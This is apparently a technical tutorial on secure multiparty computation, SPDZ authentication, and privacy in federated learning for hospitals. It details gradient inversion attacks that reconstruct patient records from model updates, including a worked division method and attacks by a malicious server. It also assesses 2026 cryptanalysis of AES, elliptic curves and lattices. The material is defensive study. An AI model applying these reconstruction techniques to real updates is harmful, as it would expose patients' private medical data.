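Protocols for a dishonest majority protect each party even if all n − 1 others collude. Two-party computation always requires this kind of protocol, because one corrupt party is already half the total. The parties need hardness assumptions unless they have a trusted dealer. Without a dealer, two parties cannot compute even the AND of two private bits securely against an adversary with unlimited computing power. A cheater can also stop the protocol before it finishes. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* groups its detailed constructions in a similar way, into those for an honest majority,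 a two-thirds honest majority, and a dishonest majority with preprocessing.

### Catching false shares with SPDZ

Plain additive sharing gives no protection against a party that lies about its share. When the hospitals combine their shares to reveal the 7, C can announce 67 instead of 66, and everyone will get 8. C can do this without knowing the secret. In training, C could use the same method to shift the weights in any direction it chose.

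SPDZ, which Ivan Damgård, Valerio Pastro, Nigel Smart and Sarah Zakarias published in 2012, catches this with an authentication code. During preprocessing, the parties create a random key, say 9, which they hold only in shares and never open. For every secret x, they also hold shares of 9 · x, so the 7 comes with shares of 63. If C turns the 7 into an 8, it must also turn the 63 into 72, which requires knowing that the key is 9. With a modulus of 101, C has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the key. Real systems use much larger moduli, which make the chance negligible.

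To check an opened value, each hospital multiplies the value by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the code. If the value is right, the results add up to 9 · 7 − 63 = 0. For the false 8, they add up to 9 · 8 − 63 = 9, and the hospitals stop. They must all commit to their results before anyone reveals one, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each result. Otherwise C could wait for the others and announce whatever number brings the total to zero.

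Adding two codes gives the code for the sum of their values. If 63 is the code for 7 and 45 is the code for 5, then 63 + 45 = 108 = 9 · 12 is the code for 12, so the hospitals can add codes just as they add shares. The triples also have codes, so products are protected too. The parties can delay checking the values they open and then check thousands at once with a random weighted sum, as long as they do so before releasing the result.

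When a check fails, the hospitals learn that somebody cheated, but in basic SPDZ they do not learn who, so a malicious hospital could repeatedly spoil the computation. The codes also do not stop a hospital from lying about its input, because data for an invented patient gets valid codes too.

### The assumptions after the cryptanalysis of 2026

In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography. None of them can affect the parts of MPC that need no hardness assumption: both kinds of secret sharing, multiplication with ready-made triples, and the SPDZ check itself. The attacks could affect garbled circuits, the methods for making triples, and the encrypted channels that carry the shares.

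Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer extension mostly rely on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-found attack on AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and the full cipher remains unbroken. Many garbling programs also use AES with a publicly known key to scramble data, so an attack that recovers a secret key does not target the property they need.

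The public-key step in oblivious transfer is more of a concern because it often relies on elliptic curves, as do many encrypted channels. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken or fully break them.

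Outsiders have used the advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier to guess whether the common 256-bit elliptic curves are still secure. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, partly because the agency still allows a larger curve and RSA, an older public-key system, for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified that larger curve and RSA, so the new list might look the same even if no attack existed. Hurst's objection weakens the inference but gives no reason to think that the 256-bit curves are safe. Anyone building an MPC system now should plan to do without them.

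A separate line of attack on elliptic curves has been published but is harmless for now. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum soon published a theoretically faster method for solving the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography rests. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, so an attack that gets its speed from that algorithm will gain nothing on keys of realistic size.

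Homomorphic encryption, which SPDZ originally used to make triples, relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, chiefly learning with errors, which involves recovering hidden numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Practical schemes use Ring-LWE, a version with extra algebraic structure, because it is faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers, reviews a quantum attack that Anthropic's AI found on some structured problems of this kind. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest versions of the new US encryption standards, on a large quantum computer that does not yet exist. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four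 papers support the security of lattice encryption.

However, CIRG estimated the computation needed for the attack only for those standards, and the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component. The standards fix that size at 256 and add components to increase security. Homomorphic encryption typically uses a single component with a size in the thousands, so its designers have more reason to recheck their parameters. Nigel Smart, one of the inventors of SPDZ, has also studied attacks that run on ordinary computers. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), he used ChatGPT to derive an attack on some forms of Ring-LWE from the refuted hypothesis, but it too is useful only at astronomical sizes. Some newer methods of generating oblivious transfers in bulk rely on the hardness of a different problem, learning parity with noise,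 which CIRG's assessment does not cover.

The cryptographic assumptions that keep medical data secret have to hold long after the training run ends. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose hospital B keeps its messages, and in ten years somebody breaks the oblivious transfer that produced the triples. B could then recover the a of 3, add it to the opened 4, and learn A's 7. Shamir's scheme is also exposed to eavesdroppers, because any two shares are enough to recover the secret. If A sent 47 and 67 over channels whose encryption is later broken, anyone who recorded them can reconstruct the line and recover the secret. The SPDZ codes only have to resist forgery until the hospitals accept the result.

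Oblivious transfer is fairly easy to secure against quantum computers, since only the first hundred or so transfers use public keys and the hospitals can switch those to a lattice-based method. They can protect their channels with the new post-quantum standards, preferably combined with a scheme built on different mathematics, as CIRG advises. Neither change protects messages that somebody has already recorded.

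## What a model update reveals

In the training step above, MPC hid hospital A's gradient of 0.6, which a server running FedSGD would have received. From that number alone, the server could have narrowed A's patient down to two possibilities. A neural network produces thousands or millions of gradient values for every batch, and with some network designs the server can recover complete records from them by division.

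### Dividing one gradient by another

Suppose the readmission model takes three facts about each patient: age, number of earlier admissions and blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. The first patient's record is x = (64, 1, 2.3). The model's first layer is fully connected, so every unit in it, called a neuron, has its own weight for each of the three facts. It also has a bias, an adjustable number that it adds at the end:

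z = w₁ · 64 + w₂ · 1 + w₃ · 2.3 + b

If z is positive, the neuron fires and passes z to the next layer. If z is negative, the ReLU function replaces it with zero.

Let c be the rate at which the loss changes as z rises, and suppose that c = −0.2. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is c. Raising the weight on age by that amount raises z by 64 times as much, so its gradient is 64 · c. The three weight gradients are therefore c · x = (−12.8, −0.2, −0.46), and the server can divide them by the bias gradient:

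(−12.8, −0.2, −0.46) / (−0.2) = (64, 1, 2.3)

The server does not need c or the patient's outcome, because c cancels in the division. Hospitals usually rescale their data before training, but they have to agree on a common scale, so whoever runs the server can probably convert the numbers back. The division fails only when the neuron does not fire, because small changes to its weights then do not affect the output and both gradients are zero.

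### How a batch mixes records, and how the mixing comes undone

A hospital normally computes its gradient over a batch, so the gradient sums the contributions of all the patients for whom the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron also fires for a second patient, with the record (80, 3, 1.1) and c = 0.1. The hospital divides the sums by the batch size, but this factor cancels too, so the table omits it.

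| | Age | Earlier admissions | Creatinine | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient's contribution | −12.8 | −0.2 | −0.46 | −0.2 |
| Second patient's contribution | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Sum that the server receives | −4.8 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.1 |
| Sum divided by the bias gradient | 48 | −1 | 3.5 | |

The result is a 48-year-old with −1 earlier admissions, which the server can reject at once. If the second patient's c had been −0.2, the division would have returned the average of the two records, (72, 2, 1.7), which the server could easily mistake for a real patient.

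If another neuron in the layer fires for the first patient only, its sums contain one contribution, so the division gives that patient's record, (64, 1, 2.3), exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses records isolated in this way to recover the others. The server runs the recovered record through its own copy of the model, tries each possible outcome, and keeps the one whose predicted bias gradient best matches what the hospital sent. A good match confirms that the record is genuine, because a blend of several patients' records will not fit under any outcome.

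The server can then compute what this patient contributed to every other neuron and subtract it. For the neuron in the table, that leaves weight gradients of (8.0, 0.3, 0.11) and a bias gradient of 0.1. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the second patient's record, (80, 3, 1.1). Each subtraction may leave another neuron with a single record, and the server repeats the process until no such neuron is left.

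If neurons fired at random, they would very rarely isolate a single record. With a batch of 100 and an even chance of firing for each record, the probability that a given neuron fires for exactly one is about 10⁻²⁸. In practice, some neurons fire for almost every record and others only for unusual ones. Each neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of possible records and fires for those on one side. This boundary can separate a single record at the edge of the group, but it can separate one in the middle only after the records around it have been removed. In one run with 1,024 neurons and 256 images, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method recovered 61 images, removing 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 in successive passes before it stalled. The atypical images came out first. If the same holds for patient data, the most exposed patients will be those with rare combinations of features, who are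 also the easiest to identify.

### Searching for a record that fits

Most networks for images do not begin with a fully connected layer, so the server cannot simply divide. It can still guess. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching, which treats the recovery of a record as an optimisation problem:

x̂ = argminₓ D(∇L(x, y), g) + λ · R(x)

Here g is the gradient that the hospital sent, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that a guessed record x with outcome y would produce, and D measures the distance between them. The server starts with random noise as its guess, computes its gradient, adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. The original attack used only D and worked on small networks. In 2020 Geiping, Bauermeister, Dröge and Moeller measured D by the angle between the gradients and added R, a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring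 pixels, which steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. This let them attack larger images and deeper networks. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues observe in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that attackers still minimise essentially the same expression.

Division returns either an exact record or a blend, whereas gradient matching returns an approximation that may be close or worthless. Gradient matching can also have more than one solution. Both patients who fit A's gradient of 0.6 would bring D to zero, so even a better search could not distinguish between them.

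An attacking server can narrow the search with a generative model, a network trained on other images to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The server then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. The result nearly always looks convincing, but its details may come from the generative model rather than the original image. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct photographs of clocks and recovered recognisable outlines, but not the time. Similarly, a generative model trained on chest X-rays could produce a plausible X-ray without the patient's tumour.

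*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three families. Guo and colleagues judged gradient matching the most practical, because it needs only the update and the model, but found its results unsatisfactory. Generative attacks depended on a trained generator, extra data or an unusual model. Closed-form attacks, which solve for the record directly as the division does, performed well, but Guo and colleagues assumed they need a malicious server, which clients could easily detect. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack also works for a server that alters nothing.

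### Do the attacks work on realistic systems?

Two papers at the same security conference in August 2025 reached opposite conclusions about gradient inversion. Du and colleagues called it "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practice. They tested gradient matching, with and without a generator, using what an honest-but-curious server would see during image training. They scored the reconstructions by perceptual distance, where 0 means identical, and regarded anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On batches of eight small images, the attack without a generator scored 0.005 after one local training step, 0.04 after two and 0.12 after four. Reconstruction gets harder with more steps because the update adds up the gradients from every step and the server never sees the weights in between. Du and colleagues tested at most ten steps, and a client with thousands of images would take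 far more.

In these experiments, the attacks worked only early in training. Against one common network, reconstructions became useless after about 15 of 100 rounds. Reconstructions also deteriorated when images were larger than about 64 by 64 pixels or batches contained more than about 30 images.

*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its attack in settings drawn from published federated projects and industrial software. Each of the 100 simulated clients held 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue and started from a network already trained on other pictures. The attack reconstructed images by matching only the largest half of the gradient entries and adding a term that steadied the search. Reconstruction quality fell from 18.4 decibels after one local step to 13.6 after twelve, which is one pass through a client's data. Higher is better, and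 anything below 10 carries no useful information. In the twelve-step setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4 per cent of the reconstructions strongly resembled the originals, against 0.35 per cent for the best rival attack. The attack still worked after thousands of rounds.

Both groups therefore agree that local training helps, but disagree about how much. A leak of even a fifth of its patients' images should still worry a hospital. Fan and colleagues' attack failed when the server could see only the sum of three clients' updates, which is a reason to hide individual updates cryptographically.

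They also disagree about how much simple defences reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues found that rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points in one test. When Fan and colleagues rounded coarsely enough to stop their attacks, the tissue model's accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

#### Missing information or a poor search

When gradient matching fails, either the gradient does not determine the image or the search has not found it. Fan and colleagues argue for the second explanation. A network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels, so the gradient supplies more equations than unknowns, and two different images are unlikely to both satisfy all of them. They also showed that an older attack had stopped well short of a solution. The gradients of its noisy reconstructions were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true gradient,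 while the gradient of the original image with heavy noise added was less than 0.1 away.

Valadi and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For two object-detection networks in their usual training mode, in over 90% of comparisons, at least one random step reduced the distance between gradients more than the step towards the true image did. For a third such network, this happened in about two-thirds of comparisons. A search starting from noise would have had little to guide it. For two image classifiers, however, the step towards the true image nearly always reduced the distance most, and the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many images fit those gradients about equally well, but a poor search would produce the same result.

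Their main conclusion is that image reconstruction by gradient matching is unlikely in modern configurations, even for a batch of one. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, and three of those five helped to write the paper on FEDn, a framework for federated learning. These five have a professional interest in the answer, but the team published its attack code and gave the attacker generous conditions: one image, one local step and a known label. On full-size images, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, and with a second image in the batch it recovered only noise. The test with random steps does not distinguish between models at this resolution, so the failed attacks are the only evidence for the result.

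#### Normalisation

Much of the difference in vulnerability between Valadi and colleagues' models came from normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation does this using the mean and variance of the current batch. This makes the gradient depend on the hidden images in a more complicated way, which hinders the attacker's search for them. If clients instead use fixed averages from earlier training, the rescaling becomes a simple linear step. A standard ResNet-18 network resisted the attack when it used batch statistics, but the attack recovered the images when it used fixed averages. A variant that normalised before each layer instead of after it was vulnerable even with batch statistics.

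Normalisation can also give the server extra information, because clients often send back running averages along with the weights. By default, each new average is 90 per cent old average and 10 per cent current batch. If the server sends out a mean of 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the mean of the hospital's batch was 10 · 0.53 − 9 · 0.50 = 0.80. Valadi and colleagues used exact batch statistics like this one to strengthen their attack.

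Their conclusion does not cover attackers who use learned generators, and they tested each setting on only one image or batch. They also warn that common medical-imaging models, which are small and work at low resolution, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. A hospital that trains such a model cannot rely on their result.

#### Why the results differ

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report in their abstract that even a passive attacker recovers 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. Another group found that even a single image is safe, but the two groups attacked very different networks. Every server in the table is honest-but-curious.

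| | Attack | First layer | Local training | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Gradient matching, with or without a generator | Mostly convolutional | Up to 10 steps | Recognisable images after the first few steps only |
| Fan and colleagues | Gradient matching | Mostly convolutional | Up to 12 steps | About a fifth of images after 12 steps |
| Valadi and colleagues | Gradient matching | Convolutional or patch-based | One step on one full-size image | Part of the image, from one of five modern classifiers |
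| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Division and subtraction | Fully connected | One step on 128 full-size images | 94.7 per cent of images, exactly |

In a fully connected layer, every pixel has its own weight in every neuron, so dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers a single image with every pixel in place. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so each weight gradient adds up contributions from hundreds of patches. The same division then gives a blend of patches, even for a single image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work.

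The paper's own result also has limits. Recovery from ImageNet fell from 94.7 per cent at a batch size of 128 to 17.5 per cent at 256. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 48 per cent at 64 to under 2 per cent at 128. Although the abstract refers to an "honestly trained network", the experiments used a two-layer network with random starting weights and a single round of FedSGD. They show what a server could recover at the start of training, but not how much would leak later.

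FedAvg is less effective at preventing the server from recovering inputs from a fully connected layer than at preventing gradient matching. Suppose a neuron fires only for the first patient throughout local training, with c = −0.2 at the first step and −0.15 at the second. The summed weight gradients are (−22.4, −0.35, −0.805) and the summed bias gradient is −0.35, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient still gives (64, 1, 2.3). This holds for plain gradient steps, whatever the values of c. The extra steps make it harder for the neuron to isolate one patient, because it must stay inactive for every other patient in every batch. They also hinder the subtraction, since the server no longer knows the weights at which the hospital computed each contribution. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended their method to FedAvg.

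These distinctions do not explain why Fan and colleagues and Valadi and colleagues got conflicting results. Both groups used gradient matching to attack modern image networks from an honest-but-curious server. Fan and colleagues report good reconstructions from batches of 64 full-size images, while Valadi and colleagues' only good reconstruction failed when they added a second image to the batch. The groups used different networks and different attacks, and each would need to run the other's attack on its own models to find out which difference matters.

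A malicious server can recover much more from an update than an honest one can, because it chooses the weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases so that many neurons fire for only one or a few records, and recovered 98 per cent of ImageNet batches of 300 without any sample data. Du and colleagues set such attacks aside as too conspicuous, since they often insert strange layers or change weights on a large scale. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the model's structure alone and can use realistic-looking weights in the later layers. The attack assumes that clients apply whatever weights they receive without checking them, and a hospital that does this is also exposed to attacks it could have detected.

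### Patient tables

Readmission models usually work on tables of patient data, and neural networks for tables commonly begin with a fully connected layer. The division therefore applies to them directly, and the resistance of convolutional networks is not relevant. Valadi and colleagues took up the subject partly because of a Swedish regulator's concerns about a readmission model, but they studied only images and leave open whether their conclusions apply to tables.

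Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi included one tabular dataset, which contained movement measurements from smartphones. Their honest-but-curious server recovered every record from batches of 64, 47.5 per cent of records from batches of 128, and 11.5 per cent from batches of 256.

Diana and colleagues' malicious server exactly recovered all 2,048 records of US income data held by a client in 11 rounds, even though the client computed each gradient over all of them. A simplified version of the attack uses two neurons that depend only on age, one active above 60 and the other above 65. The server chooses the later layers so that, after rescaling, each patient over 65 contributes equally to both neurons' gradients. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's then leaves only the contribution of patients between 60 and 65. If there is one such patient, dividing the remaining weight gradient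 by the remaining bias gradient gives the record. If there are several, the server uses more closely spaced boundaries in the next round. The actual attack replaces age with a random combination of all the features and tests hundreds of boundaries at once.

Attackers who reconstructed tables used to be unable to tell true records from false ones, which seemed to give tables some protection. A failed image looks like noise, but a false record such as (72, 2, 1.7) can look like a real patient. An earlier method that Diana and colleagues used for comparison found nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not pick out. Their own attack checks for false records by having the server redraw the last layer's weights every round. This changes the proportions in any blend of records, while a single record keeps giving multiples of the same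 three numbers. The attack produced no false records on the income data.

Neither paper tested clinical tables, but the algebra is the same whether a column contains income or creatinine. Real hospitals would differ from the papers' experiments in batch size, the number of local steps and how distinctive the patients are.

Logistic regression leaks less per round than a network whose neurons each respond to only some patients, because every patient contributes to the same few sums. A hospital that computes its gradient over 300 patients reveals one combination of all 300 records. If the batch has only one patient, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives the exact record. A hospital that takes part in many rounds also reveals a new combination each time, because the predictions change with the model's weights. Enough rounds could in principle give as many equations as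 unknowns, which suggests that the records could be determined but does not show that anyone could solve for them.

### Clinical text

Text is harder to recover by gradient matching than images are, because words are discrete. A search can darken a pixel slightly, but it can't move gradually from "benign" to "malignant". Du and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the attacks posed a limited threat to language models, partly because clients often send only a small part of the gradient.

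Newer attacks avoid the search. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of several hundred numbers or more. When such a list enters a layer, it plays the same part as x in the division, so the layer's gradient is a combination of the lists for the tokens in the text. A 2024 attack called DAGER tests which tokens in the vocabulary could have gone into that combination. The test stops working once the batch contains so many tokens that nearly any token would pass. According to *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), DAGER does not rely on the older assumption that clients also train the table of token lists, which they usually leave frozen. But *SOMP* (2026) reports that DAGER requires a prohibitive amount of computation for long texts and large batches, and proposes a method that first narrows down the candidates.

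Sending less of the gradient has not proved a reliable defence. In LoRA, a popular way of adapting a large language model, clients freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect reconstruction from these matrices alone, averaged over 100 text samples, with the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Both models are small by current standards, and the task was to classify text, whereas most language models now generate it. But *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing attacks on modern models may understate the risk, because small numerical errors cause some of these attacks to fail.

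The attacker can also be a participant rather than the server. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes one participant stealing text from another, which in a hospital federation would mean one hospital stealing another's text.

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* comes closer to clinical practice because it tests on discharge summaries and chest X-ray reports. It assumes a malicious server that can change the model's structure, and it splits the reports into 32-token pieces. It measures the worst case, so its results do not show how much an honest-but-curious server would learn from complete reports.

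### What a failed attack can establish

A successful attack proves that a system leaks, but a failed one proves only that a particular attack did not work on a particular model and dataset. In Valadi and colleagues' tests, the attack on one object detector at first returned a uniform grey image. The search relied on changes in a distance that varied by only about one part in ten billion, and ordinary rounding erased those changes. When the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic, a faint outline of the scene appeared.

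Better methods have had a similar effect. On batches of 16 small photographs, three older attacks scored between 9.9 and 11.3 decibels, close to worthless, while Fan and colleagues' attack scored 23.1 by recovering more of what the gradients already contained. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines starting weights that earlier attacks struggle with. In their best case, Zhu, Yang and colleagues raised the quality of gradient matching from 25.4 to 47.7 decibels. They also report fine-grained recovery throughout training, whereas Du and colleagues had found a year earlier that the attacks worked only in the early rounds. A server that kept a hospital's old updates could try each new method on them.

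The papers also contain theorems, but these guarantee less privacy than they may seem to. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one other batch gives the same gradient. But the other batch might differ only in a few unimportant pixels, and even when the alternatives differ a lot, the server may learn plenty, as it did when it narrowed hospital A's patient down to two possibilities. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attacker's error, and this limit grows with the square root of batch size and image resolution. A hospital needs a lower limit, because an upper limit doesn't prevent the attacker from reconstructing the data with little or no error.

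A simulation proof for an MPC protocol covers every efficient attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold. Failed attacks on plain federated learning can't establish such a guarantee, however many there are.

Failed attacks can still help a hospital compare designs and estimate what someone with today's published tools could recover. For the results to be useful, the hospital has to test its own model, with its own batch sizes and number of local steps, against the strongest attack that applies to that setup. If the first layer is fully connected, it should try the division before any search and check the patients with the most unusual records first.

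## Where federated learning uses cryptography

Plain federated learning uses cryptography only to protect its connections, so the server can still carry out the attacks in the last section. But the server needs only the sum of the updates to average them. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum without revealing any individual update.

### Masks that cancel

Most later work builds on a protocol from Google. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues sketched it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) and published the full version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

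Suppose the three hospitals' updates for a single weight, scaled to whole numbers, are 5, 8 and 2. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +20 | −20 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +7 | | −7 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +11 | −11 | 0 |
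| Sent to the server | 32 | −1 | −16 | 15 |

The server receives 32, −1 and −16 and adds them to get 15. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, for the same reason as in secret sharing. Modulo 101, the server would receive 32, 100 and 85, and any three updates that add up to 15 would fit those messages equally well.

The hospitals need a fresh mask for every weight in every round, and sending each other millions of random numbers would take too long. Instead, each pair agrees on a short seed and feeds it to a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands the seed into as many random-looking numbers as the model has weights.

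Each pair agrees on a seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works even though the server relays all the messages. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 101. A picks a secret exponent, 7, and announces 2⁷ modulo 101, which is 27. B picks 9 and announces 2⁹ modulo 101, which is 7. A raises B's 7 to the power 7, B raises A's 27 to the power 9, and both get 90 modulo 101. The server has seen 27 and 7, but to find 90 it would have to work out one of the exponents, which is easy with numbers this small but should be infeasible at full size.

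Secure aggregation can also hide how many patients each hospital has. In the first example of federated averaging, one hospital had 100 patients and a weight of 0.2, and another had 300 patients and a weight of 0.6. Each hospital can mask its patient count and its weight multiplied by that count. The server then learns only the two totals, 100 + 300 = 400 and 20 + 180 = 200, and divides the second by the first to get 0.5.

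### When a hospital drops out

Suppose C's connection fails after the masks are agreed. The server has 32 and −1, which add up to 31, but A's and B's updates add up to 13. The other 18 is the sum of the masks 7 and 11, which C's masked update would have cancelled. To prepare for this, every hospital splits its secret exponent into Shamir shares at the start of the round and sends them, encrypted, to the others. After C drops out, the remaining hospitals give the server their shares of C's exponent. The server uses them to rebuild C's seeds, regenerates the two masks and subtracts them.

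This repair can expose a hospital's update. If C was merely slow, its −16 may arrive after the server has learned the 7 and the 11, and the server can then compute C's update as −16 + 7 + 11 = 2. A dishonest server could do the same to any hospital by pretending that the hospital had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second mask that only it knows. If these masks are 4, 13 and 30, the hospitals now send 36, 12 and 14. Each hospital also splits the seed of its second mask into shares. For each hospital, the server must ask the others for either shares of the exponent, if that hospital dropped out, or shares of the second seed, if it did not. An honest hospital never gives out both kinds of share about the same hospital. If C's 14 arrives late, the server can remove the 7 and the 11, but the result, 32, still contains the mask of 30.

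### Servers that lie about who is left

A malicious server might tell A that C has dropped out and tell B that C is still there, to collect both kinds of share. The version of the protocol for malicious servers adds a round to prevent this. Every hospital signs the list of survivors it received, and releases its shares only after seeing valid signatures on the same list from at least t hospitals. The threshold t is also the number of shares the server needs to rebuild a secret.

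To get two contradictory lists accepted, the server needs 2t signatures. An honest hospital signs one list, but a hospital that colludes with the server can sign both. With n hospitals, of which c collude, the server can therefore collect at most n + c signatures, and the protocol is safe if

2t > n + c

If none of our three hospitals colludes, t = 2 is enough, and the round can still finish after one dropout. If one of them might collude with the server, t must be 3, and a single dropout stops the round.

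The signatures help only if the hospitals know each other's genuine public keys. Otherwise the server could impersonate B and C to hospital A, collect all of A's shares and remove A's masks. Phones have no easy way to check each other's keys, but three hospitals can exchange them in advance.

The cryptanalysis of 2026 cast doubt on the common 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, which Bonawitz and colleagues used for key agreement in their prototype. The server relays every public key and every encrypted share, so if it kept a full record of a round and later broke the curve, it could rebuild all the masks and read each hospital's update. Hospitals setting up a federation now should plan for a lattice-based key exchange and adapt the dropout procedure to it.

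### MPC for one function

Secure aggregation is MPC with addition as the agreed function. Bonawitz and colleagues prove it secure with a simulator, as for any other MPC protocol. In the example without dropouts, a simulator that knows only the total, 15, can draw two of the masked messages at random and choose the third to give that total.

All other computation runs on plaintext. Each hospital receives the current model, runs its own patients' records through it and computes the gradient with ordinary software, so it needs no Beaver triples, hidden comparisons or substitute for the sigmoid. Secure aggregation adds much less overhead than training on secret shares because it reveals one sum per round and leaves the model readable.

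Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking the individual updates it adds up. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues guarantees privacy for honest participants, but not a correct result if some participants cheat. A malicious hospital could send double its real update, and the server would see only a slightly odd total. Most defences against poisoned updates compare clients' updates with each other, so they need access to each one.

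### Summing under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption can produce the same sum without masks. Each hospital encrypts its update, the server adds the ciphertexts, and the result decrypts to 15. But anyone who holds the decryption key can also decrypt a single hospital's update, so the protection depends on who has the key.

In *Federated Learning*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) use a trusted authority that creates one secret key and gives a copy to every client. The server has no copy, so it cannot read the updates, their sum or the trained model, whereas with masks it learns the sum. However, Correia and colleagues have to assume that no client colludes with the server, because a single client's key would let the server read everyone's updates.

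Homomorphic ciphertexts are also far larger than the numbers they encrypt. To avoid uploading updates in this form, clients in Correia and colleagues' system encrypt them with a compact cipher called PASTA and send only its key under homomorphic encryption. The server then converts the updates into homomorphic ciphertexts without seeing their contents. In a test with 12 clients and handwritten digits, this cut uploads more than 2,000-fold compared with homomorphic encryption alone, but multiplied the server's computation for each client by about 15,600. The model reached 97.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.9 per cent without encryption.

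The hospitals can avoid both the trusted authority and the shared key by generating a key in pieces, so that nobody ever holds all of it. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) use such a scheme, which requires a chosen number of clients to cooperate to decrypt anything. They prove that the server must still be honest if the clients decrypt whatever it sends them, because clients can't tell one ciphertext from another. A dishonest server could send A's update instead of the sum. Three hospitals could prevent this by sending each other signed copies of their ciphertexts and repeating the addition themselves before they help decrypt the result.

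### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement of which program is running, a feature called remote attestation. The hospitals could check this statement, then send encrypted updates to the protected program, which would release only their sum. They would not need masks or homomorphic encryption, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program.

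In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues suggested a smaller role for such hardware. Phones that cannot verify each other's keys depend on the server to pass the keys on honestly, and attested hardware could run just that step. Google's newer keyboard system, described in the first section, gives protected hardware a much larger role by sending it encrypted training data.

### Newer protocols

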